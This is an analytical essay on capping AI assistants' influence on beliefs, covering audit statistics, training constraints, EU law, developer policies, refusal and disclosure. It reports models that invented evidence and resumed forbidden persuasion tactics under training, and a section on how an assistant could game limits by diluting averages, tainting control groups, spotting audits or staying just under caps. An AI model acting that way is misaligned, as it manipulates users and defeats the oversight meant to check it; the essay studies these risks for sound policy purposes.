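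The condition fails when all the assistants lean the same way, because no mixture of them can then remove the bias. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average. For ChatGPT, the evidence from the 2026 American midterms is mixed. In a study described in CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), 167 people in five closely contested states asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts, with its memory of them on and off. Memory tilted the answers slightly towards the user's own party, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.07), and such a tilt would largely cancel out across an electorate. But when users asked whom they should have voted for, 34 of the 616 answers named a better match, in most cases a Democrat.

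Campaigns are a more reliable source of opposing pressure, because both sides can buy the same tools. But they have trouble getting people to listen. One Democratic firm told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations with voters, or roughly one for every 86 texts. An assistant that people already consult does not have this problem, so a campaign may not be able to offset its influence.

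In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not shown up in the real world. This may be partly because effects on different users offset each other, and partly because few political arguments reach people through chatbots. A uniform 2-point shift would still be hard to detect from outside, because election polls are commonly off by more than that.

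If regulators adopted a population limit, they would have to decide whose average it applies to. Suppose all five assistants push their users' beliefs up by 2 points. Each moves the whole electorate's average belief by only 0.4 points, so each complies with a limit of just under 1 point, but together they change the election result. If the limit applies instead to the average over each assistant's own users, all five break it.

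## Whether either limit can be checked and enforced

To check whether assistants comply with any of these limits, an auditor must measure how far each one moved people's beliefs. A randomised comparison can measure this for a group of users. The auditor randomly assigns half the users to discuss a claim with the assistant and the other half to discuss something unrelated with it, and asks everyone before and after how strongly they believe the claim. The difference between the two groups' average changes in belief is the assistant's average effect.

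### The size of the experiment

The number of people required depends on how much belief changes vary from person to person. By the usual standard, a test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time and detect a real effect 80% of the time. This takes

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)².

Belief changes in PUPPET had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so detecting an average effect of 1 point requires about 7,600 people in each group (2 × 7.84 × 22²). An effect of 3 points requires about 840 per group, and an effect of 10 points about 76. Smith and colleagues made a similar calculation when they planned their test of on-screen notices. They expected an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, which would be nearly 8 points in PUPPET, and calculated that they needed 130 people per group, close to the 128 given by the formula used here.

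A large developer could easily find 15,200 users to test one claim. But a population limit applies to each question separately, so checking 1,000 political questions would take 15 million people, or fewer people who each answer many questions. Checking the effect on a small subset of users also requires a large sample. If one user in 300 is severely vulnerable, a random sample needs nearly 2.3 million people per group to include 7,600 vulnerable users.

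### Effects on one person

No user can be in both groups, so the comparison measures only the signed average of the effects, not their average size or the effect on any one user.

Suppose all users start at 50% on some claim. In the group that talks about something else, the day's news leaves half at 40% and half at 60%. The group that discusses the claim with the assistant also ends up half at 40% and half at 60%. The auditor would see these results if the assistant had no effect on anyone. The auditor would also see them if the assistant raised to 60% everyone who would have ended at 40%, and lowered to 40% everyone who would have ended at 60%, which is a 20-point effect on every user.

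Statisticians can still work out the range of possibilities, using what they call Makarov bounds. Let F₁(y) be the share of the assistant's group whose belief changed by y points or less, and F₀(y) the same share for the other group. According to the version in *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014), the share of users on whom the effect was d points or less is at least

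the largest value, over all y, of F₁(y) − F₀(y − d).

Suppose the average effect is 1 point and changes in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 22. For d = 10, the largest value is 16%. The assistant may therefore have raised beliefs by more than 10 points in anywhere from 0% to 84% of users. If it did so in 84%, the beliefs of the other 16% would have to fall by more than 45 points on average to keep the mean at 1. That is hard to believe, but the experiment does not rule it out. The average absolute effect could be anywhere from 1 to 35 points.

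Recruiting more people does not help. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) shows that, whatever the results in the two groups, some pattern of individual effects reaches the bound. Comparing similar people may help, since, as *Partial Identification and Inference for Conditional Distributions of Treatment Effects* (2021) points out, the bounds can be narrower within a subgroup. If an auditor compares only users with the same prior and asks more careful questions, changes in belief should vary less:

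| Standard deviation of changes | People per group to detect a 1-point average effect | Largest possible share raised by over 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 points | 7,600 | 84% |
| 10 points | 1,570 | 65% |
| 5 points | 390 | 37% |
| 2 points | 63 | 2% |

Medicine has the same problem. A drug that helps on average may harm some patients. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) describes how researchers use Makarov bounds to estimate how many patients are harmed.

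Showing that an assistant breaks a per-conversation limit is easier than showing that it complies. If the limit is 10 points and the average effect is 14, the assistant must have moved somebody's belief by more than 10. The spread of belief changes can also reveal a violation. If the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points in the comparison group and 22 in the assistant's group, the individual effects must have a standard deviation of at least 12. Effects that all lie between −10 and +10 can't have a standard deviation above 10.

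An auditor could ask users to report their beliefs before and after a conversation and measure the change. But this method also attributes changes caused by news or random variation in users' answers to the assistant. If the difference between a user's two answers varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the assistant will appear to break a 10-point cap for about 32% of users, even if it has influenced none of them.

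### Estimating shifts from transcripts

Few users would tolerate questions about their beliefs before and after every conversation. A developer might instead have a language model read the transcript and estimate how much the user's beliefs changed. Shen and colleagues tested four models on the PUPPET conversations. Each model received the conversation, the statement and the participant's first rating of it, and predicted the second.

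The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average shift every time. Adding the participant's age, personality and other details made no consistent difference.

Errors this large make the predictions nearly useless for enforcing a per-conversation limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, a user whose predicted shift is zero has a 62% chance of having moved more than 10 points in either direction. For a user whose predicted shift is 20 points, the chance is 76%.

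An average limit can be checked with less accurate predictions than a per-conversation limit, because errors in opposite directions cancel. GPT-4o's predictions were too low by 1.3 points on average, Gemini 2.0 Flash's were too high by 2.1 and Llama 3.1's by 2.8, while DeepSeek-V3.1's had no clear bias. Any of them could help check a 10-point cap on the signed average, but not a 1-point cap. Llama's predictions were also less accurate when the assistant had a harmful aim, which is when an auditor most needs accurate predictions.

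Existing manipulation detectors can't reliably measure how much people's beliefs change, because their scores were almost unrelated to the size of the shifts. Shen and colleagues explain that detecting manipulative language is a different task from predicting its effect, and that subtle steering can change people's beliefs without triggering a detector.

Language models may also misjudge what moves people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' reactions with those of people in an online forum who confirmed whether a reply had changed their view. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. An auditor who relied on such models could miss an assistant that persuades users by appealing to their fears.

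### Asking during the conversation

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people what they believed after each message from GPT-5, which was trying to persuade them. Their system, PersuasionTrace, divided the participants into two groups. The 44 people in the first group ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average. The 40 in the second moved sharply toward it early on, then partly back, and ended about 44 points closer. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group well. The groups may be less distinct than they look, because a clustering method can split even a continuous range of responses in two.

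Because the jump comes early, checking a per-conversation limit with a rating at the end misses the peak, and a safeguard that waits for the third or fourth message may come too late. But Moore, Goodman and colleagues warn that asking people repeatedly can itself change their behaviour and may encourage them to keep their answers stable.

Simulated users would be cheaper, but they can be badly wrong. In the same study, one persuader only repeated that the proposition was true or false. When ordinary language models played the user, this persuader shifted their beliefs more than GPT-5 did, in one case by 89 points, compared with less than 1 for GPT-5's arguments. The repeater ranked first or second of six persuaders with these simulated users, but last with a simulated user that kept an explicit record of its beliefs and updated them by rule.

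### What users notice

If users could tell when an assistant was steering them, their complaints might replace some auditing. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether users could tell, using 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each chose a book from a real catalogue in which the experimenters had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

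| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% did when it hid its intent. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's success at persuading people.

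Choosing sponsored titles at random makes it possible to audit an assistant without asking people about their beliefs. People who chose at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so sales records alone are enough to measure the average effect, but nobody can tell which people the chatbot influenced. If the search group shows what users of the persuasive chatbot would have done without it, then between 63% and 100% of those users who chose a sponsored book would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one.

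People resist manipulation better when they are told about it as it happens. Smith and colleagues tested an interface called DISARM, which tags manipulative replies, highlights the relevant words and names the hidden aim. Participants without it moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful aim, and those with it moved 3.3. The shifts varied almost as much with DISARM (standard deviation 22.6) as without it (25.0). If the shifts in both groups follow a bell curve, about 38% of people with DISARM still moved more than 10 points towards the aim, compared with 58% of those without it. DISARM would therefore have brought this assistant within a 10-point limit on the signed average, but not within a 10-point limit on each conversation.

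The assistant planned each reply in advance and DISARM read the plan, so Smith and colleagues did not have to detect the tactics. When they tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them. A developer can read the instructions that a business customer gives the assistant, so the developer could supply part of what DISARM needs. But no such instructions exist for a goal that the model picked up in training.

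### Building a limit into training

A developer could train the assistant to respect a limit instead of checking conversations afterwards. Researchers training models not to give harmful answers have already had to choose between an average limit and an individual one.

The usual method for shaping an assistant's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated two kinds of preference. One model scores how helpful an answer is (its reward), and another scores how harmful it is (its cost), with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. They first state their goal as a limit on every answer:

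maximise average reward, subject to cost ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer.

They then replace it, because guaranteeing the safety of every possible answer is difficult with reinforcement learning. The version they train on limits only the average:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d is a number that the developer sets to make the limit stricter. During training, the algorithm subtracts λ times the left-hand side of the limit from the reward. It raises λ while the average is too high and lowers it when there is room to spare.

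Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting problem "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5. The model complies with d at zero, although the second answer is unsafe. Their method, RePO, brings back the limit on every answer by maximising

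average reward − λ × average of max(cost, 0).

Safe answers now count as zero, so they cannot offset unsafe ones, and the average penalty in the example is 2.5. The same method turned a per-conversation limit on belief into an average limit on a different function. In RePO, λ never falls, and it rises, up to a maximum, as long as any answer in the training sample is unsafe.

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on two small models, using the cost model from Safe RLHF to judge the answers:

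| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.2 | 44% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% |
| | RePO | −13.9 | 96% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Basic instruction training | 7.5 | 42% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% |
| | RePO | −12.4 | 91% |

After Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe. RePO did better on both models without making them less helpful than they were at the start, but some answers still broke the limit it aims to enforce on every answer. RePO's results were also weaker when GPT-4 was the judge. GPT-4 rated only 72% of the RePO-trained Alpaca model's answers safe, though that was still more than the 51% after Safe RLHF.

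Later work has mostly looked for something between the two. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole range of a model's costs, from the mildest answers to the worst, with that of a reference model. A developer can turn this comparison into something like the tail limit on belief shifts by giving more weight to the worst answers. Without such weights, improvements in some answers can again offset higher costs in others, because the training rule adds up the improvements and ignores any part of the range where costs rise. Suppose half of the reference model's answers have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 10, while the new model's costs are −20 and 15. The rule counts this as a large improvement, although the new model's worst answers are worse.

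*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, which trains on the worst fraction of a model's possible answers to each prompt. This guards against a rare bad answer to a common question. It offers less protection to a few vulnerable people whom the model reliably answers badly, unless the developer also gives their prompts extra weight. The average limit remains common, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes it as the standard form of the problem.

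All these methods limit harmfulness, and applying them to belief change is an inference. The quantity to limit would be the size of the user's shift minus the cap, which the developer would need a model to estimate. Noise is a particular problem for RePO's version. If randomness in users' answers gives the measured shifts a standard deviation of 10 points, the average excess over a 10-point cap is 1.7 points even if the assistant influences nobody. The penalty weight λ would then climb to its maximum, and training would penalize the assistant for shifts it didn't cause. A limit on the signed average does not have this problem.

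### Training on belief change alone

Rewarding a model for changing beliefs, with no limit on the change, makes it less honest. In courtroom experiments by Wei and colleagues, models trained with this reward invented more evidence and used over 25% more misleading or coercive tactics per case. One model used false information in 73% of cases after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training against a sceptical one. The models also made more things up when they were later asked to sell a house or give nutrition advice, although they had not trained on either task.

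Some of the invented claims were mistakes. Wei and colleagues found that as training went on, the models became worse at judging whether the evidence supported their own false claims. Extra training made them almost perfect at recognising such claims, but they still used about as many misleading and coercive tactics as before.

Instructions and good examples also had only a temporary effect. A list of permitted and forbidden tactics at first reduced misconduct by 6% in one model and 14% in the other, and honest demonstrations reduced it further. But once training rewarded belief change, the models quickly went back to the forbidden tactics, sometimes after writing in their reasoning that the rules prohibited them.

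Lasting improvement required a penalty in the reward itself, which made the models less persuasive. With the penalty and the list of tactics, the belief shifts the two models produced grew by 27% and 26% over training, compared with 76% and 132% with the unrestricted reward and no list. Honest demonstrations from a stronger model raised these gains to 31% and 49%.

The penalty is fixed, so it also lets a large enough gain outweigh a violation. Each type of tactic subtracts 0.3 from the score, on a scale where moving the juror from certain of innocence to certain of guilt earns 1. A lie that raises the juror's belief in guilt by 40 percentage points therefore still adds 0.1 to the score. The penalty also counts each type only once per trial, so a second lie adds no further penalty.

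A cap on belief change would remove the reward for exceeding it, but would not restrict the tactics a model uses within it. If inventing evidence is the easiest way to shift beliefs by 10 points, training under a 10-point cap would still reward inventing evidence.

### Ways to game each limit

An assistant can dilute its average with conversations in which it persuades nobody. If the limit counts upward shifts as positive and downward shifts as negative, the assistant can also cancel out the shifts that win acceptances. Suppose 500 trusting users think there is a 30% chance that the phone plan suits them, and another 500 think there is a 20% chance. If the assistant raises the first group to 50% and lowers the second to zero, its average shift is zero. It still gains 500 acceptances and loses none, because the second group would not have accepted the plan at 20% either.

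The assistant could also interfere with the experiment. If the comparison group talks to the same assistant about the weather, and it praises the phone plan there too, both groups' results rise by 20 points and the measured effect is zero. The auditor can prevent this by giving the comparison group a different assistant or none. Questions about beliefs may also reveal the audit to the assistant, so it is safer to ask them in a separate survey that the assistant cannot see.

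The obvious way to evade a per-conversation limit is to stop just short of the cap and continue the next day. With exact measurements, an auditor would see a suspicious number of shifts just below 10 points, but noise of 10 points would hide this pattern. If a language model estimates the shifts, the assistant can learn to persuade in ways whose effect the model underestimates, such as emotional appeals. However, hiding persuasion makes it less effective. In the bookshop experiment, the chatbot that concealed its intent kept a little under half of the persuasive chatbot's advantage over the search engine.

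Both limits also fail if the assistant changes a belief that they do not cover. In the adviser example, the user must be 50% sure that the plan suits her before she accepts, because she thinks a wrong acceptance is as bad as a wrong rejection. If the assistant stresses that she can cancel at any time, until she thinks a wrong acceptance is only 3/7 as bad as a wrong rejection, she will accept at 30%, which is how sure she was at the start. All 1,000 users then accept, although their belief that the plan suits them has not changed. An auditor who compared purchases instead of beliefs would detect the effect, because nobody buys the plan without the conversation.

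## Limiting the means instead of the amount: present laws and policies

The main alternative to both limits is a rule about how an assistant may change a belief, whatever the size of the change. Suppose the phone plan is hard to cancel, and the assistant gets the user to accept it by lying that she can cancel at any time. A cap on how strongly she believes the plan suits her would not stop the lie, but a ban on lying would. Present laws and company policies mostly restrict the means of persuasion, though several add conditions about how serious the harm is or how many people it reaches.

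### Rational persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) gives the definitions that Google DeepMind uses in its tests. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about their goals and relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so the persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

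Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two harms. Every attempt at manipulation does *process harm*, even if it fails, because it does not respect the person's ability to decide for herself. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt changes what she believes or does, and the change is bad for her. A cap on belief shifts is closer to a limit on outcome harm, but it counts good and bad changes alike.

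Two invented cases show how differently the rules work:

- A user thinks a false rumour is 80% likely to be true. The assistant openly disagrees and shows her reliable evidence, and her belief falls to 20%.
- Another user is 49% sure that the phone plan suits her. The assistant invents a satisfied customer with the same habits, her belief rises to 50%, and she accepts.

A 10-point cap on each conversation forbids larger changes in belief even when the assistant doesn't manipulate the user, and it allows manipulation that causes smaller changes. A rule against manipulation does the reverse, which is surely the better result in both cases.

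The self-interested adviser is harder to classify. If the user knows its messaging policy, she draws the right conclusion from each recommendation, and the assistant hides nothing about its aim. This is arguably rational persuasion by DeepMind's definition, even though half the recommendations are wrong. If she thinks the recommendations are more reliable than they are, the same messages mislead her. A rule on means therefore has to consider what the user understands as well as what the assistant writes.

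Such a rule also doesn't account for small effects on many people. An assistant could cause the 2-point shift that decided the vote on the new tax by giving accurate arguments and openly stating its opinion, without manipulating anyone.

Definitions of manipulation vary even within DeepMind. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a summary for the public, describes it as tricking people into harmful choices. An assistant that used invented statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting might not count as manipulative under that definition, but it would under the one Akbulut and colleagues use.

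### How much manipulation adds to persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, testing three topics (public policy, investment and health supplements) separately in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one version the model was told to use manipulative tactics, and in the other it was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

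Among participants who started out on the other side, these shares crossed the midpoint of the scale:

| Subject | One-sided cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The instruction to manipulate made a significant difference to these shares only for health supplements, but it greatly changed the model's behaviour. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency, compared with 8.8% without the instruction.

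Some tactics may have been counterproductive. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when the model blamed an out-group or cast doubt on the participants' sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

In the policy and investment experiments, a ban on manipulative tactics would have removed most of the process harm but little of the persuasion, so it would not much help anyone who worries about the amount of influence. However, the experiments do not show how well fully rational persuasion works, because even the model told not to deceive hid its goal, which DeepMind's definition does not allow.

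Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find the cues. The model was correct on about 95% of clear examples. It agreed with human readers only 57% of the time on a set chosen for its difficult cases, and experts and lay readers hardly agreed with one another either. A rule on means doesn't require a baseline or a noisy belief scale, but people have to agree on what counts as fearmongering.

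### The EU AI Act

European law bans some manipulation by AI outright. Article 5(1)(a), in the EU AI Act's *Chapter II*, has four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
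4. The result causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition concerns means, while the third and fourth concern amounts of distortion and harm, without giving a figure for either. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret these terms, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The Commission takes material distortion to mean a substantial impact on behaviour, beyond a minor influence. The prohibition does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes much as DeepMind does, so honestly correcting the rumour is legal however much it changes the user's beliefs.

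The invented customer is probably legal under Article 5 too, because process harm alone does not break this law. The lie changed the user's decision, but an unsuitable phone plan is unlikely to count as significant harm. In one of its examples, the Commission even allows a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it.

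Consumer law suits the phone plan example better. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices applies if a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy, even without significant harm. The Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if a trader distorts it in the presentation.

The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 use the word "average" in a different sense from an average limit. They ask authorities to consider whether a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an "average" individual in the group it targets. This test comes from consumer law, which does not require proof that a practice would affect a particular percentage of people. If the manipulation is personalised or harms a vulnerable group, authorities may look at specific individuals instead. A developer whose assistant seriously harmed 2% of its users by manipulating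 them therefore could not expect to be excused because it treated the other 98% well.

The manipulation does not have to be intentional, either. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback, as happened in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. The Commission exempts incidental behaviour if the developer has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

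A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies when a system exploits the vulnerability, materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm, even if the system uses no manipulative technique. Heavy debt can qualify as a specific social or economic situation but loneliness can't, though the first ban may still apply. The airline passenger in the test by Jiang and colleagues might belong to the protected group, but a court would have to decide whether losing $270 by taking the voucher was significant harm for someone in her position.

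When judging how serious a harm is, the Commission considers how many people it affects and whether several actions add up. But it also requires the effects on individuals to be material and significant in every case. Moving a million voters by 2 points each would probably not meet that requirement, even if the assistant used deception, because no single voter suffers much.

### Rules about large populations

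The EU also addresses harm on that scale in its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks the code requires them to assess. The definition covers the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort what "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" believe or do.

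That list includes persuasion and does not require it to be dishonest. The definition therefore covers some cases that Article 5 does not, such as a campaign that shifts an electorate with one-sided but accurate arguments, if that counts as strategic distortion. It also covers influence on a single minister or general. It does not cover an assistant talking an ordinary user into a bad loan, unless the same thing happens to very many people.

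The definition contains no number. Developers divide each risk into tiers in their own safety frameworks and use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, so a developer could choose a cap on average belief change as a tier. At the third meeting of the taskforce of companies that signed the code, members were still discussing how to define realistic scenarios for manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

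Google DeepMind (2025) announced its own threshold in September 2025. It concerns models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). This is closer than the AI Act to a limit on the amount of belief change, but Google gives no figure for "substantially", and King calls the threshold exploratory.

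Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) also applies to what a model can do, not to what it does in any conversation. Its threshold for manipulation covers misuse that could reasonably lead to large-scale harm. If a model reaches the threshold, Google must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to outsiders. Google considers, among other things, whether other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, in which case releasing another adds little risk. A user's protection can therefore depend on what Google's competitors have already released. For some other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, Google also tracks a lower level of capability, but it has not set one for manipulation.

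### Rules for how models behave

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for what their models should do in conversation. In its December 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to steer users to pursue an agenda of the models' own. Steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasizing some viewpoints. This would rule out much of what the self-interested adviser does, if the agenda were the model's own. OpenAI separately promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

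In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a rough test, Anthropic adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

Anthropic also notes that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The same reasoning underlies a population limit, but Anthropic sets no limit on how far opinion may move. It instead asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own opinions and encourage independent thinking.

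| Rule | What it restricts | Who has to be affected | How large an effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative techniques, exploiting vulnerability | A person or a group | Material distortion and significant harm |
| EU code of practice | Risk of strategic distortion | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Each developer sets its own tiers |
| Google's threshold | A capability that people could misuse | People in high-stakes contexts, on a large scale | Substantial change |
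| OpenAI's Model Spec | Steering towards an agenda, large-scale or targeted manipulation | Any user, or society | Any |
| Anthropic's constitution | Influence by illegitimate means | Any user, with extra care because there are so many | Any |

None of these rules sets a numerical limit on how much beliefs may change, so a cap of either kind would be new. The two bans in the AI Act and the rules for model behaviour resemble a per-conversation limit, because mistreating one user can be enough to break them. The code and Google's threshold are closer to a limit on the total effect across a population.

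### Refusing to persuade

A developer can also train a model to refuse to argue for certain conclusions. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested such refusals for the research organisation FAR.AI in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They instructed models to persuade a user of various claims, from harmless opinions to support for terrorism and child abuse, and counted how often the models tried.

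When FAR.AI first ran the test in August 2025, even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. Six months later, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in almost none, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures can't be used to judge current products. They show that near-total refusal is feasible and that a new version can undo it. A setting can matter just as much. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade in about 90% of harmful cases when set to reason briefly, but in about 25% when set to reason at length.

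Refusal works best on subjects where hardly anyone wants the argument made. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. Extending refusals to every disputed subject would also block essays, debating practice and honest corrections.

The test also counts attempts, not their effects. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro likewise found more attempts at manipulation than in earlier models but no evidence of greater success. Kowal and colleagues reply that the odds of changing a participant's belief in Google's study had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that the study had too few participants to show whether the increase was real.

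The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that safeguards against manipulation may make assistants less useful, and DeepMind's health experiments hint at this. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in health safeguards may have made its conversations less engaging. When it had no instruction to manipulate, participants rated its helpfulness at 2.71 out of 5 on health and 4.25 on public policy. It was also less persuasive on health than the cards were. But the cards for the health experiments were unusually persuasive, and the two topics differ in other ways, so safeguards may not explain these results.

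### Disclosing the intent to persuade

Disclosure restricts an assistant less than refusal, because the assistant can keep arguing as long as the user knows what it is trying to do. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required developers to ensure that chatbot users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared that kind of notice with one that reveals the chatbot's purpose.

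In one study, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for an assigned position. Everyone used the same chatbot, which was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence while hiding its goal. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. The third saw the label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would take and the order to conceal its aim.

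| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label alone made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, realised that they had talked to an AI. Adding the instructions cut the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). That reduction would have brought this chatbot within a 10-point limit on the signed average, although the researchers set no limit and the chatbot's arguments stayed the same.

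Disclosure brings real users a little closer to the Bayesian user, who knows the assistant's messaging policy. Suppose the phone company's assistant recommends the plan to everybody, and users trust its recommendations as if they were 80/20 messages. All 1,000 users accept. If they learn that everybody gets the same advice, their belief stays at 30% and nobody accepts. But the assistant can then switch to the policy that works best on users who know what it is doing, and 600 accept. Disclosure therefore removes the assistant's gain from misplaced trust but not its gain from selecting its messages. The card in the experiment disclosed even less than this, because it revealed the chatbot's aim but not how often its advice was wrong.

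Disclosure may weaken an honest correction only slightly. In the experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues, belief fell by only about a sixth less when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, though the study could not reliably detect so small a difference. If the result holds, disclosure has an advantage over both caps, because it would reduce hidden persuasion more than open persuasion. This could be partly because the card in the British experiment revealed an order to conceal, which an honest assistant would not have. Participants who saw the card also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, so a government or charity that uses a chatbot openly may lose some trust.

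The experiment covered a single conversation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that users may stop paying attention to a notice they see every day. They also chose policies on which AI had already proved persuasive. Most importantly, the honesty of a notice depends on the company that writes it, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.
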